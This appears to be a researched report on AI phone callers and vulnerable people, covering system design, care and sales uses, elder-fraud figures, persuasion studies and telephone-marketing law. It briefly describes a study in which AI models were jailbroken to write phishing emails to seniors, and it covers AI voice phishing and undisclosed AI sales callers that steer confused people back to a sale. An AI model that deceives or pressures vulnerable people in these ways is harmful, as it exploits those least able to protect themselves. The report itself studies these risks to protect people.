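# How AI callers can recognise and protect vulnerable people during a live call

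## What AI callers are and whom they may harm

An AI caller is a software agent that holds a live spoken conversation over the telephone, whether it placed the call or answered it. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, composes each reply from what the person has just said, whereas recorded messages and keypad menus use lines written in advance. The operator is the organisation that deploys the AI caller and is responsible for what it does. The operator may be a care service, an insurer, a seller or a charity.

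Some people who receive these calls are confused, ill, frightened or newly widowed. A good human caller often notices and slows down, stops selling or fetches a colleague. Whether an AI caller can do the same depends first on how much information about the person reaches it through the call.

### How an AI caller works

The older design, still common, is the cascaded system, a chain of separate programs. As sound arrives, one program estimates whether the person has finished speaking. Traditionally it relies on a stretch of silence, but newer systems also use the meaning of the words. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text. The language model receives that text, along with the conversation so far and the operator's standing instructions, and generates a reply. It may also look something up or transfer the call. A speech synthesiser then turns the reply into speech, and the process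 repeats when the person next speaks.

The language model learns about the person only through text. If a woman waits four seconds and then says, with her voice breaking, that she is fine, the model receives the words "I'm fine". *X-Talk* (2025), a paper on systems of this type, says the design makes poor use of intonation, emphasis and emotional tone, among other things. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds overlapping speech, when both parties talk at once. Engineers can restore some of this information, for instance by timing the pauses and attaching a note to the transcript. An advantage of the chain is that each stage can leave a record. If a call goes wrong, an investigator can see whether the recogniser got the words wrong or the language model replied badly to a correct transcript.

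A speech-to-speech model takes in sound and produces sound directly. Because it does not rely on a transcript, tone, sighs and hesitations can in principle affect the reply. Some of these models also take in sound while they are speaking. Moshi, one of the systems that Xu and colleagues describe, processes the person's voice and its own as two parallel streams, with a theoretical delay of about 160 milliseconds. The decisions of speech-to-speech models are harder to inspect, although Moshi produces internal text that gives some view of them. *FireRedChat* (2025) describes an in-between design, in which a single model takes in the audio and works out the reply, and a separate program speaks it.

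In practice, speech models do not always recognise emotion better than cascades. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared four speech models, which took in sound but answered in text, with cascades, some of which used the same language models as the speech models. In one test, the systems sorted 2,610 lines of dialogue from the television series *Friends* into seven emotions. The strongest cascade, working only from a transcript, got 51.8% right. The three speech models that anyone can download scored between 30.2% and 43.6%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 51.9%, about the same as the cascade, and was better at spotting sarcasm, by 68.1% to 60.0%. But it coped worse with noise. When Billa added a babble of other voices as loud as the speaker, Gemini's accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative fell by 10.2 percentage points, while the cascade's fell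 by 2.6.

All four models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. Still, a buyer should not rely on a vendor's claim that a model "hears tone", because a model can receive the sound of a voice and barely use it. Only a test on the kinds of people and phone lines the operator will encounter can show whether the model uses tone.

Neither design gets more information than the call transmits, so an AI caller cannot see unopened post on the hall table or a daughter shaking her head in the doorway.

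### Where operators use them, and who gains

The best-known example is in South Korea, where more than a fifth of the population is over 65 and there are too few social workers. Talking Buddy, a service from the technology company Naver Cloud, phones tens of thousands of older people who live alone in isolation or poverty. It began during the pandemic as a program that asked only whether the person had a fever. According to The Star's *‘They said AI saved me’* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, it now holds conversations of two to five minutes, all monitored by human social workers. ICT&health's *When no one calls, AI does* lists sleep, medicines, exercise and how the person feels as the usual topics. The calls have flagged hundreds of emergencies. The system's design also causes problems, as it sometimes cuts people off in mid-sentence and a loud television can disrupt it.

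On the island of Jeju, the calls come twice a week and staff follow the conversations (Smart City Korea, 2024). Cheongyeon began selling a daily check-in call in August 2026, which *AI가 부모님 말벗 된다...청연케어 안부콜 출시* (백, 2026) presents as relief for people in their fifties and sixties who look after ageing parents. A successful wellness call benefits the older person, the company, and the relative or local authority that could not have made the call. *네이버, 의료 AI 이어 시니어 케어까지···헬스케어 사업판 키운다* (유, 2026) reports that Naver is extending its care calls from local governments into private health care.

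On insurance hotlines, by contrast, the person calls in. In early 2025, eHealth, a US health insurance marketplace, put an AI agent on its phone line for Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that mostly covers people aged 65 and over. The agent collects personal details, checks eligibility and reads out the required disclosures, then connects the caller to a licensed human, according to Qorus' *eHealth launches AI voice agents to transform health insurance shopping experience* (2025). Callers could spend hours in the queue during the autumn enrolment season, according to destinationCRM's *eHealth Gives Callers the Regal Treatment*. The agent shortens their wait, and eHealth earns a fixed sum for each member it enrols in the private plans called Medicare Advantage. eHealth's *Open Enrollment Recap* (2026) reports that 24.8% of the people helped by the AI agent went on to enrol in such a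 plan, against 22.3% of those who went through its traditional screeners. It does not explain how callers ended up with the agent or a screener, and a higher enrolment rate does not show that the extra enrolments suited the people who made them.

People who get real estate calls have usually not asked for them. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) relays the account of an ABC Radio host in Brisbane who took calls from a "real estate assistant" named Daniel and needed several minutes to realise that she was not talking to a human. She said the system did not disclose at the outset that it was an AI or that it was recording. Jean Burgess, a professor at the centre, thinks Daniel probably runs on an ordinary language model, and she points out that an operator can instruct such a model to stay in role and steer the conversation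 back to the commercial goal. If someone wanders off the subject because she is muddled or upset, a system following that instruction will steer her back, even though her wandering is the best sign the call will offer that she is vulnerable.

Companies choose whether their AI callers disclose what they are. "Ben", an AI voice that rings New Zealanders for an Auckland company called NestEdge, introduces itself as an AI agent, according to *Why a mysterious AI voice with a NZ accent has been cold-calling* (Gosavi, 2026). In Britain, a platform named Estate Agents.ai phones the old contacts in an agency's database to find out who might move within six months, then passes the likely sellers to the branch, according to Property Industry Eye's *Estate agency leads to be contacted by AI voice system*. A successful call gets the estate agent a listing, but it benefits the homeowner only if she was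 already thinking of selling.

Fundraising is the least documented of the four uses. Shankaran, the founder of a voice-agent company called CallSphere, advertises AI calls to people who give $500 to $10,000 a year, at 40 cents a call compared with $20 to $30 for a volunteer phone bank. The advertisement shows that such calls are on sale, but not how many charities place them. In *Counterfeit Generosity*, Chappell objects to the idea of a tool that can "ask anyone for money at any time, in any voice". The charity and its cause gain from a successful call, and the vendor collects its fee. The donor receives no goods, only any satisfaction that comes from having intended to give.

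Operators of wellness calls and sales calls therefore have different incentives. Raising an alert is part of the purpose of a wellness call, but ending a sales call early because the person sounded confused costs somebody a commission. A sales operator has to choose to build a system that detects confusion, against its own short-term interest.

### Who counts as vulnerable

This report uses the definition of a vulnerable customer from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) describes a vulnerable customer as a person whose circumstances put them at unusual risk of harm, "particularly when a firm is not acting with appropriate levels of care". Vulnerability in this sense therefore depends partly on how the caller behaves, and a careful caller can reduce it.

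The FCA names four drivers that raise the risk of vulnerability. Health covers illness, disability, poor hearing or sight, addiction and cognitive impairment. Life events include bereavement, job loss, divorce and domestic abuse. Low resilience means having little ability to absorb a financial or emotional shock, for example because of low savings or heavy debts. Low capability includes limited knowledge of money or confidence in managing it, poor literacy, English or digital skills, and little or no access to help.

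On these criteria, 46% of UK adults, some 24 million people, had at least one characteristic of vulnerability in February 2020, rising to 53% by October. An AI caller that flagged everyone with a characteristic would therefore flag about half of all adults. The FCA treats vulnerability as a spectrum and notes that many people with these characteristics will come to no harm. It also advises firms not to use the word "vulnerable" to customers, who may not want the label. The guidance addresses the financial firms that the FCA regulates, so most charities and estate agents fall outside it. Parts of it are also dated. In July 2026 the FCA added a note directing firms to its newer Consumer Duty pages for its latest expectations on delivering good outcomes, though the definition of vulnerability still stands.

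Vulnerability can be lasting or temporary. Dementia does not go away, though it may be much more obvious in the evening than in the morning. A hospital stay, one of the FCA's examples, may be over in a week. Customer files are therefore an unreliable guide. A record from the spring will not show that a customer's husband died in June, and a note made in the week of his funeral may be wrong about her a year later. Often an AI caller can find out about a temporary state only during the call itself.

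Four overlapping groups matter most on the telephone, and the largest is older people. They may ask the caller to repeat things, answer a slightly different question from the one they heard, or take a long time to reach the phone. Most of this comes from poor hearing and stiff knees and is not evidence of cognitive decline. The Star cites a forecast that dementia cases in South Korea will double to 2 million by 2044, which implies about 1 million today. More than 10 million South Koreans, a fifth of the population, are over 65, so roughly nine in ten of them do not have dementia. A system that treated age as the sign of vulnerability would insult most older people and miss vulnerable younger ones, such as a 45-year-old man whose wife died last week.

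People with cognitive impairment include those with dementia, a brain injury or learning difficulties, and they can be any age. On a call they may ask the same question twice in three minutes, lose the thread, struggle to find a common word, or agree pleasantly to everything. Many hide their impairment. A 72-year-old South Korean woman with mild impairment, who had forgotten the name of a fruit she had just eaten, asked the New York Times to print only her surname because of the stigma of dementia. People can remain polite on the phone after losing much of their memory, so a short call may not reveal the impairment. Some services are now designed for these people. Campaign Asia's *AI answers family calls for dementia patients in South Korea* describes A.I.ways Call, which imitates relatives' voices to comfort people with dementia.

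People in distress may cry, go silent, or give very short or very fast answers. According to the FCA, people under stress may also grow preoccupied and careless about risk, and so agree to things they would normally refuse. A person's words alone can make their condition seem more or less serious than it is. A supervisor of the Korean calls told the New York Times that older people who say they are so weak they are ready to die often mean it as a figure of speech, and that staff who follow up often find them cheerful. Chung Yun-hee, who was 77 when she told her story, managed only a few strained words to Talking Buddy before she hung up, and she was in surgery within hours.

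Bereaved people are easy to miss because many sound composed. An AI caller may hurt a widow with its first sentence by asking for her husband by name. If she answers "He's not here", the caller may well assume he is out and call back later.

### The capacity to decide, and the operator's choices

A vulnerable person can usually still make her own decisions. Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand the information that a particular decision needs, remember it long enough, weigh it, and communicate a choice. It can differ between decisions and change over time. A woman may be able to say whether she would like another call tomorrow but unable, in the same minute, to compare two insurance plans, which she may manage after a night's sleep. Nobody has or lacks capacity for every decision merely because of a diagnosis or their age, although the FCA's inclusion of "low mental capacity"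 among its health characteristics makes it sound like a fixed trait. A foolish choice does not prove a lack of capacity either, since a widow may fully understand a request, weigh it, and still give away more than her children would like.

On a five-minute call, an AI caller can pick up cues and respond to them with care, but it cannot assess capacity. A cue is anything in the words, the voice or the course of the call that suggests the person may be vulnerable.

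The operator therefore has several choices to make before the first call. It has to decide whom to call, which depends partly on who already loses money to callers, and what the system should say in its opening seconds. It also has to decide what the system should listen for in the person's words, and perhaps in their voice, and when it should act. A false alarm may patronise a competent adult, while a miss may let the system take money from a confused one, and any threshold that makes one of these errors less likely makes the other more likely. When the system acts, it might speak more slowly, drop its request for a sale or a gift, or hand the call to a trained human. A written flag could prevent the same problem on a later call, but it also records information about the person's health that they never asked anyone to keep. Finally, the operator needs a way to check that these measures work,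 preferably on simulated calls, before the system calls vulnerable people such as the recently bereaved.

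## What the evidence on elder fraud shows

The best evidence on who loses money to callers comes from fraud cases, because some victims file complaints and two US agencies publish the totals. Losses to lawful callers are much harder to count, because a person who regrets a gift or an insurance plan has no crime to report.

### How much older people lose

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects complaints about internet-related crime, including a good deal of telephone fraud, through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints in 2025 and reported losing $7.748 billion. Complaints rose 37% from 2024, and reported losses rose 59%. Losses exceeded $100,000 each for 12,444 of these people.

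Nearly half of the rise in complaints comes from phishing and spoofing, in which a criminal poses as a trusted organisation. Older people filed 2,856 of these complaints in 2023 and 48,064 in 2025, while the total from all ages fell by more than a third. That looks more like a change in how people label their complaints than a seventeenfold rise in crime. Losses are a better guide than complaint counts. Phishing and spoofing cost older people only $77 million, while fake investments, mostly in cryptocurrency, cost them $3.5 billion, nearly twice as much as the year before.

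The telephone matters most in two kinds of fraud that the FBI groups together as call-centre fraud. In tech-support fraud, someone offers to fix a computer that has nothing wrong with it. In government impersonation, the caller pretends to be an official. People over 60 filed about 30,000 of the 80,000 complaints about these two frauds and lost $1.45 billion, half of the total losses. Older people filed only 126 complaints about fake charities and lost $3.5 million, but these figures may be too low because someone who gives $50 to a fake charity may never find out it was fake.

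In a separate count by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, older adults reported losing about $2.4 billion in 2024, four times as much as in 2020. These figures come from Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*, which summarises the agency's December 2025 report to Congress. The FTC highlighted the growing number of people who lose more than $100,000.

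Both agencies miss most victims, because some people feel ashamed, some fear that their children will take over their bank account, and some never realise they were defrauded. The FTC therefore uses survey evidence on how few victims complain to scale up the reported losses. AllMind AI's news digest *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year* puts the 2024 estimate between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, four to thirty-four times the reported figure.

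The range is so wide because losses above $100,000 make up about 68% of the reported money. If people who lose $200,000 are as unlikely to report it as people who lose $200, each large complaint represents many unreported losses, and the estimate rises sharply. If people who lose that much usually report it, the estimate stays near the bottom of the range. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. The Consumer Federation of America estimated 2025 losses for all ages at $148 billion, about seven times what victims reported to the FBI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The reported figures are best read as a minimum, and $81.5 billion as the top of the estimated range.

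### Are older people the easiest victims?

The FBI considers older people an attractive target because they tend to have more money and may be readier to talk to strangers, according to Entrepreneur's *Your next scam call could sound exactly like your child*. The FBI's figures by age do not fit very well with the common belief that older people are also the easiest to fool. The last column here divides each group's losses by its complaints.

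| Age | Complaints, 2025 | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

People over 60 filed the most complaints, but they filed fewer per person than people in their forties. About twice as many Americans are over 60 as are in their forties, yet they filed only 20% more complaints. The average amount of money involved in a complaint rises with every age band, and is more than twice as high for people over 60 as for people in their forties.

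The pattern also appears in medians, which a few enormous losses distort less than they distort averages. In the FTC's 2018 data, older adults were the least likely to report losing money to fraud, but their median loss was higher than that of younger adults, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Says Protecting Older Americans is One of Its "Top Priorities"*. Older adults' larger savings probably explain much of the difference in losses, because a 25-year-old with $3,000 in the bank cannot easily lose $100,000.

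There could still be a real difference in susceptibility between older and younger people that complaint figures don't show. Older victims may be less likely to complain, and a person with dementia may not notice that the money is gone. The figures also don't show how many attempts each group faced, so someone who resists nineteen fraudulent calls and gives in to the twentieth counts the same as someone who gives in to the first.

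Older people's share of complaints also varies with the type of fraud. They filed about half of complaints about fake lotteries and inheritances and 44% of those about romance fraud, but only 12% of those about fake jobs. In the FTC's data for 2024, they were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to tech-support fraud, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. Many of these frauds depend on a long conversation with a stranger, so older people's low overall rate of complaints is little reassurance for an operator that phones them. Still, age predicts how much a person stands to lose better than it predicts whether a caller can fool them.

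### What makes a person susceptible

Researchers at Rush University in Chicago have followed a group of older volunteers for many years, testing their memory and thinking annually. *Scam Awareness Related to Incident Alzheimer Dementia and Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Boyle and colleagues, 2019) reports on 935 of them who had no dementia when they completed a short questionnaire about scam awareness. The questions included whether they answered the phone without knowing who was calling and whether they found it hard to end a call from a telemarketer. Over roughly six years, 151 of them developed Alzheimer's dementia. Each point lower in scam awareness was associated with about a 50% higher risk of developing it, even after the researchers adjusted for cognitive test scores.

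A person's judgement about callers may therefore weaken before anyone diagnoses an impairment that a customer file could record. But the link is statistical, across a group. Five in six volunteers did not develop Alzheimer's dementia during the study, and many people find it hard to hang up because they were brought up to be polite.

Questionnaires also depend on what people say about themselves. Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, staged a harmless fraud instead. They posed as an invented government agency and contacted 644 older people (average age about 85) about a supposed problem with their benefits. More than two-thirds did not engage. About 15% engaged but raised doubts, and about 16% engaged without raising any.

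People who stayed on the line but voiced doubts did best on tests of cognition and financial knowledge, while those who went along without question had the lowest awareness of scams. Staying on the line is therefore poor evidence of confusion. The participants were volunteers in a long-running study in one part of the United States, and no younger group took the same test, so the experiment does not show whether people of 85 are easier to fool than people of 45.

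Loneliness also seems to matter. In a national survey of more than 4,000 older Americans, fraud was about three times as common among people who were both very depressed and short of satisfying social contact as among everyone else (Lichtenberg, Stickney and Paulson, 2013, *Is Psychological Vulnerability Related to the Experience of Fraud in Older Adults?*).

Organised criminals also look for signs of vulnerability when choosing victims. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from compounds in Southeast Asia where criminal syndicates run romance-baiting scams. In these scams, the fraudster builds a friendship or romance over weeks, then steers the victim into a fake investment. Most of the interviewees were low-level workers, many of them trafficked. They described screening new contacts for wealth and for signs such as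 loneliness, eagerness for connection and low scepticism, then dropping the rest. An AI caller that detects loneliness could be used to protect people or to select them for fraud, depending on its operator's instructions.

There is less evidence on bereavement. A death often brings loneliness, and it can leave someone managing money that their husband or wife always handled. There is good reason to expect extra risk in the months afterwards, but it comes mainly from the findings about loneliness.

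### What AI adds

AI appears in only a small part of the fraud that older people report. In 2025, they filed 3,143 AI-related complaints with the FBI. The $352 million they lost in these cases was less than 5% of their total reported losses. But victims can report AI only if they notice it, and the FBI thinks many do not.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 simulated phishing emails written by AI to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked a link in at least one email. One of them was an 85-year-old retired physician who had recently almost lost money in a real scam before his bank declined the transaction.

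Someone who clicks a link in an email does not necessarily go on to lose money. The study also had no human-written emails and no younger volunteers for comparison, so it cannot show that AI made the messages more convincing or that age made the readers less careful. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more cautious.

Gressel and colleagues compared AI with humans in a simulation of the trust-building stage of romance-baiting. For a week, 22 people from a university's wider community exchanged text messages with two new acquaintances, unaware that one was a chatbot. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' methods but kept the friendship platonic. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The chatbot persuaded ten participants (46%) and the human persuaded four (18%), though the sample was small.

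The participants also reported more trust in the chatbot, and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One called it a very good listener. The comparison has weaknesses beyond its small size. The human partners had six hours of training and none of the experience of real scammers, and the humans and the chatbot recommended different apps on different pretexts. Even so, the result is relevant to wellness calls, because the patient, attentive conversation that makes them worthwhile may also make people readier to do what the caller suggests.

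A much larger study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), gave 4,100 US adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked whether they would comply. Across five scenarios, 16.5% said they would or might. The figure reached 36% when the caller used a cloned voice to pose as a sister in distress. Because participants were responding to an imagined situation and the percentages include people who were unsure, the results are probably a better guide to which appeals work than to how many people would pay.

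The researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, reports that the caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance better than anything else they measured, whether or not the listener thought the voice was human. Listeners were also suspicious of everyone and mistook most of the human callers for AI. Realising that a caller is a machine therefore does not necessarily protect a person from it.

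Heiding and colleagues think AI callers are dangerous mainly because they cost less than human ones. They estimate that a criminal would lose $27 an hour paying human callers US wages, but would earn $1 to $3 an hour using the better AI systems. However, syndicates do not pay US wages, and insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than AI.

The closest experiment for lawful operators is one in which AI callers phoned about 4,300 US adults to argue about politics. Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* that participants first answered questions about government spending on defence and on aid to the poor. An AI caller, a cascaded system built around the language model GPT-4o, then argued with each of them about one of the two subjects.

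In Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), calls of two or three minutes shifted people's views, on average, towards the side the AI caller argued for. The researchers told participants beforehand that they would be dealing with AI, so persuasion did not depend on hiding it. They set out to test whether a male voice persuades better than a female one, and found no overall difference. Women's views shifted more than men's, and views on defence shifted more than views on aid to the poor.

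Other experiments suggest that such effects can be modest or short-lived. OpenAI found that spoken conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with humans did, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). A week later, the shift had almost disappeared. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), 4,423 registered voters enrolled on a platform where an AI tried to influence them without their knowledge, and their views barely changed.

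Newer models do better in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, and raised nearly three times as much for charity as the canvassers did. The advantage came largely from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could match it. A telephone call imposes much the same limits, because people listen more slowly than they read. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power found in these studies has not appeared outside them.

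The fact that changes in opinion fade after a week offers little protection on a sales or fundraising call, because the change only has to last until the person reads out a card number. None of these persuasion experiments focused on people with cognitive impairment, and the people who struggle most with a call are unlikely to enrol in an online study. How strongly an AI caller can influence them is unknown.

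### What carries over to lawful callers

Fraud against older people relies on a small set of pressure tactics. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026), which covers scams that mostly affect older people, lists urgency, authority, fear, excitement and emotional bonding among them. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) draws a similar set from earlier research on scam calls. The insiders' accounts add secrecy and repeated contact, since workers in the compounds move victims to private channels and write to them for weeks. Lawful callers can use milder forms of most of these tactics, sometimes without thinking of them as pressure.

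| Pressure tactic | In fraud | In a lawful call |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | A grandchild needs bail money tonight | The discount ends today |
| Authority | The caller poses as a tax official | A private insurer sounds like a government scheme |
| Fear | The victim faces arrest or a frozen account | The customer might lose her cover |
| Reward | A lottery prize awaits a small fee | A free gift comes with the order |
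| Emotional bonding | An online companion declares love | A friendly voice asks after the grandchildren, then asks for money |
| Secrecy | The victim must not tell the bank | The caller wants an answer before she can ring her daughter |
| Repeat contact | A second criminal offers to recover the lost money | The operator keeps calling people who agreed before |

Repeat contact concentrates harm on people who have already given in once. The FBI received 2,529 complaints from people over 60 about fake services that offer to recover money lost to fraud. Reported losses were $541 million, though that sum may include money lost in the earlier fraud. A lawful operator that ranks its call list by past purchases or gifts may also phone the most compliant people most often, including both loyal customers and people who cannot say no.

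Whether a tactic is unfair depends on context. An enrolment deadline may be real, and a caller who never mentioned it would do the person a disservice. But someone who cannot follow the explanation cannot tell a real deadline from an invented one, and both put the same pressure on her.

Lawful operators differ from criminals first of all in intent. A charity that phones a confused widow does not mean to steal from her. That matters to a court and to the charity's reputation, but it does not return her money. An AI caller can also pressure people without its operator meaning any harm. An operator that adjusts its system to win more sales could end up with more urgent wording simply because urgent wording sells.

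A more reliable difference is that a regulator can trace a lawful operator through its name, address and bank account. In *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025*, the FTC (2025) describes several traceable firms that it accused of misleading older people. Publishers Clearing House, which runs prize draws, allegedly led people to believe that buying something would help them win. Lifewatch allegedly made at least a billion unsolicited automated calls to sell medical alarms. Its telemarketers often said the alarm was free, and customers then discovered a monthly fee. A court order permanently banned the defendants from telemarketing.

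These firms also had to return money, which criminals rarely do. The FTC sent more than $18 million to 281,274 Publishers Clearing House customers, or about $65 each. By contrast, the FBI team that freezes stolen transfers secured about $33 million for older victims in 2025, against reported losses of $7.7 billion.

An operator can cancel a sale or return a gift the same week, without waiting for a regulator. The FTC and the state of Florida sued Lifewatch in 2015, but the first refund cheques didn't go out until December 2021, when a customer who was 80 at the start of the case would have been about 86.

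## Deciding whom to call and what to say first

Avoiding a bad call protects people better than refunding them afterwards, and an operator makes most of the important decisions before anyone speaks. It has to confirm that it is allowed to call each number, remove the people it should not call, and write an opening that a tired or confused listener can follow.

### Whether the law allows the call

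The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, enforces the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The Act forbids calling a home with "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand or an exemption applies, according to an FCC proposal on AI calls (FCC, 2024). Congress had recordings in mind, so vendors could once argue that the Act did not cover AI callers. The FCC (2024) ended that argument on 8 February 2024, ruling unanimously and with immediate effect that AI-generated voices are "artificial".

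A telemarketer who uses an AI voice therefore needs the person's prior express written consent, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). This applies even if a human agent on the line controls the voice. Spoken consent is generally enough for a wellness call, because the caller isn't selling anything. The Act restricts only placing calls, so this rule doesn't apply to eHealth's Medicare line, which answers them. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law, so calling 10,000 numbers without the required consent could cost an operator $5 million.

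The written-consent rule is less secure than it was in 2024. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act, and Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2026) describes two recent decisions that bear on whether prerecorded sales calls need written consent. If spoken consent is enough, an operator could rely on a "yes" that a confused woman gave on an earlier call and has since forgotten. A form at least leaves a record that her daughter can read. An operator that cares about vulnerable people should keep collecting written consent whatever the courts decide.

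British law sets stricter rules for automated sales calls than for live ones, under the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces. The ICO's *What are the rules on live direct marketing calls?* explains that a company may make most live sales calls without consent, provided that the person has not objected and the number is not on the national opt-out register. An automated sales call needs the person's prior consent to automated calls specifically.

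An AI caller fits neither category neatly. The stricter rule covers "recorded matter" sent by a system that dials a list of numbers and transmits sounds "which are not live speech". *Hello, is it generative voice AI you're looking for?*, an article by the law firm SMB, points out that the regulations do not define these terms. The ICO's *What are live direct marketing calls?* describes a live call as one where a live person is speaking, which rules out an AI caller. But an AI caller's sentences are not recordings either, so a vendor might hope that neither category applies.

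Treating AI calls as live rather than automated looks risky after the case described in the ICO's *Home Improvement Marketing Ltd monetary penalty notice* (2025). Voice actors had recorded lines for "Jo", "Helen" and "Ian", and agents in overseas call centres listened to each person and picked the next clip to play. The ICO still treated these as automated calls. It fined the company £300,000 for 2.4 million of them, and a sister company £250,000 for 9.5 million more. One man who complained about the sister company was 91 and had cancer, and his wife had advanced Alzheimer's, according to the ICO's *Warning over robo calls as energy firms fined half a million pounds* (2025). The clips were recordings, so the case does not settle how the law treats generated speech, but it makes it hard to argue that an AI call is more "live" than one in which a human chose every reply. The maximum fine was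 £500,000 at the time, and Parliament has since raised it to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

The wording is less open to dispute in the European Union, because national laws based on the ePrivacy Directive require prior consent for marketing calls made by systems that work without human intervention.

Bought lists may include people who never gave valid consent to be called. In Britain, consent to hear from "partners" or "selected third parties" is not valid, and a buyer cannot rely on the seller's assurances. In the United States, the FCC tried to make consent forms name a single seller, but a federal appeals court struck the rule down in January 2025, so one tick on a website may still expose an older person to calls from dozens of insurers.

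Consent also becomes less reliable with time. A man who ticked a box in 2023 may have dementia now. The British regulations require that he consents "for the time being", but they set no expiry date, so the operator has to choose one. A year seems long for anything that involves money.

### What the operator owes a vulnerable customer

An operator can have valid consent and still treat the person badly. Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting what the person does in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It has been in force since February 2025. Formal enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, and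 fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

Suppose a sales system ends up pressing on whenever someone gets confused, because confused people tend to say yes. The ban can apply even if nobody intended this, since it covers effects as well as aims. Significant harm is the difficult part to prove. A man who puts his savings into an unsuitable investment has a strong case, but a woman who ends up with a €15 monthly subscription may not, even if the same system has sold it to thousands of people like her. The article does not mention grief or loneliness. A healthy, well-off widow of 50 would have to argue that bereavement is a "social situation", which would be difficult.

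Telling people that they are talking to an AI does not by itself make a call legal. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) point out that a system can meet the disclosure rules and still be illegal under Article 5.

British financial firms have a broader duty that does not depend on anyone proving exploitation. Under the FCA's Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for its retail customers, including by avoiding foreseeable harm. It must also communicate in a way its likely audience can understand, and test important messages where appropriate. The FCA's vulnerability guidance describes how to do this in practice, for example by having staff who can recognise signs of need and respond flexibly. The Duty makes no exception for software, so an insurer is responsible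 for its AI caller as it would be for a human employee.

In March 2025 the FCA published a review of how firms treat vulnerable customers. The FCA found good practice, but also weaknesses in how firms monitor the results these customers get, and it left its guidance unchanged. An insurer with an AI caller could easily repeat that failing by tracking the average length of its calls and the share that end in a sale, but not whether people who sounded confused bought the wrong policy more often than everyone else.

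Australia relies less on the firm's judgement. Since October 2021 it has banned firms from offering most financial products to consumers during unsolicited phone calls. Consent to a call must be positive, voluntary and clear, and it lapses after six weeks. The ban protects a woman with dementia even if nobody has noticed her condition. It also blocks some calls that would have helped her, and it doesn't cover calls selling non-financial products such as solar panels. Britain has similar bans for a few products. The ICO's rules allow pension sales calls only from scheme trustees, managers or FCA-authorised firms, and then only with the person's consent or within an existing client relationship that meets strict conditions.

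### Whom to leave off the list

Before each campaign the operator compares its list with several sets of records, none of which is complete.

| Record | What it tells the operator | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| National do-not-call register | The person at this number does not want sales calls | People who never registered |
| The operator's own suppression list | This person has told this operator to stop | Requests that a contractor failed to pass on |
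| Death records | The customer has died | Recent deaths, and who now answers his phone |
| Reassigned-number database (US) | The number may now belong to a stranger | A widow who keeps the same line |
| Register of powers of attorney | Someone else has authority to act for the customer | Whether the customer can decide for herself today |
| Trusted contact on file | Whom to ring if staff are worried | Any right to decide on her behalf |

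Britain's do-not-call register is the Telephone Preference Service. Registration is free and takes effect after 28 days. In March 2026 the ICO fined a company that sold pendant alarms, which older people press for help after a fall, for breaking the rules on live calls, including the ban on ringing registered numbers without consent (the ICO's *Birmingham based pendant alarm company fined £100,000 for making unsolicited marketing calls* (2026)). A company selling a product designed for frail people will almost certainly have many of them on its call list.

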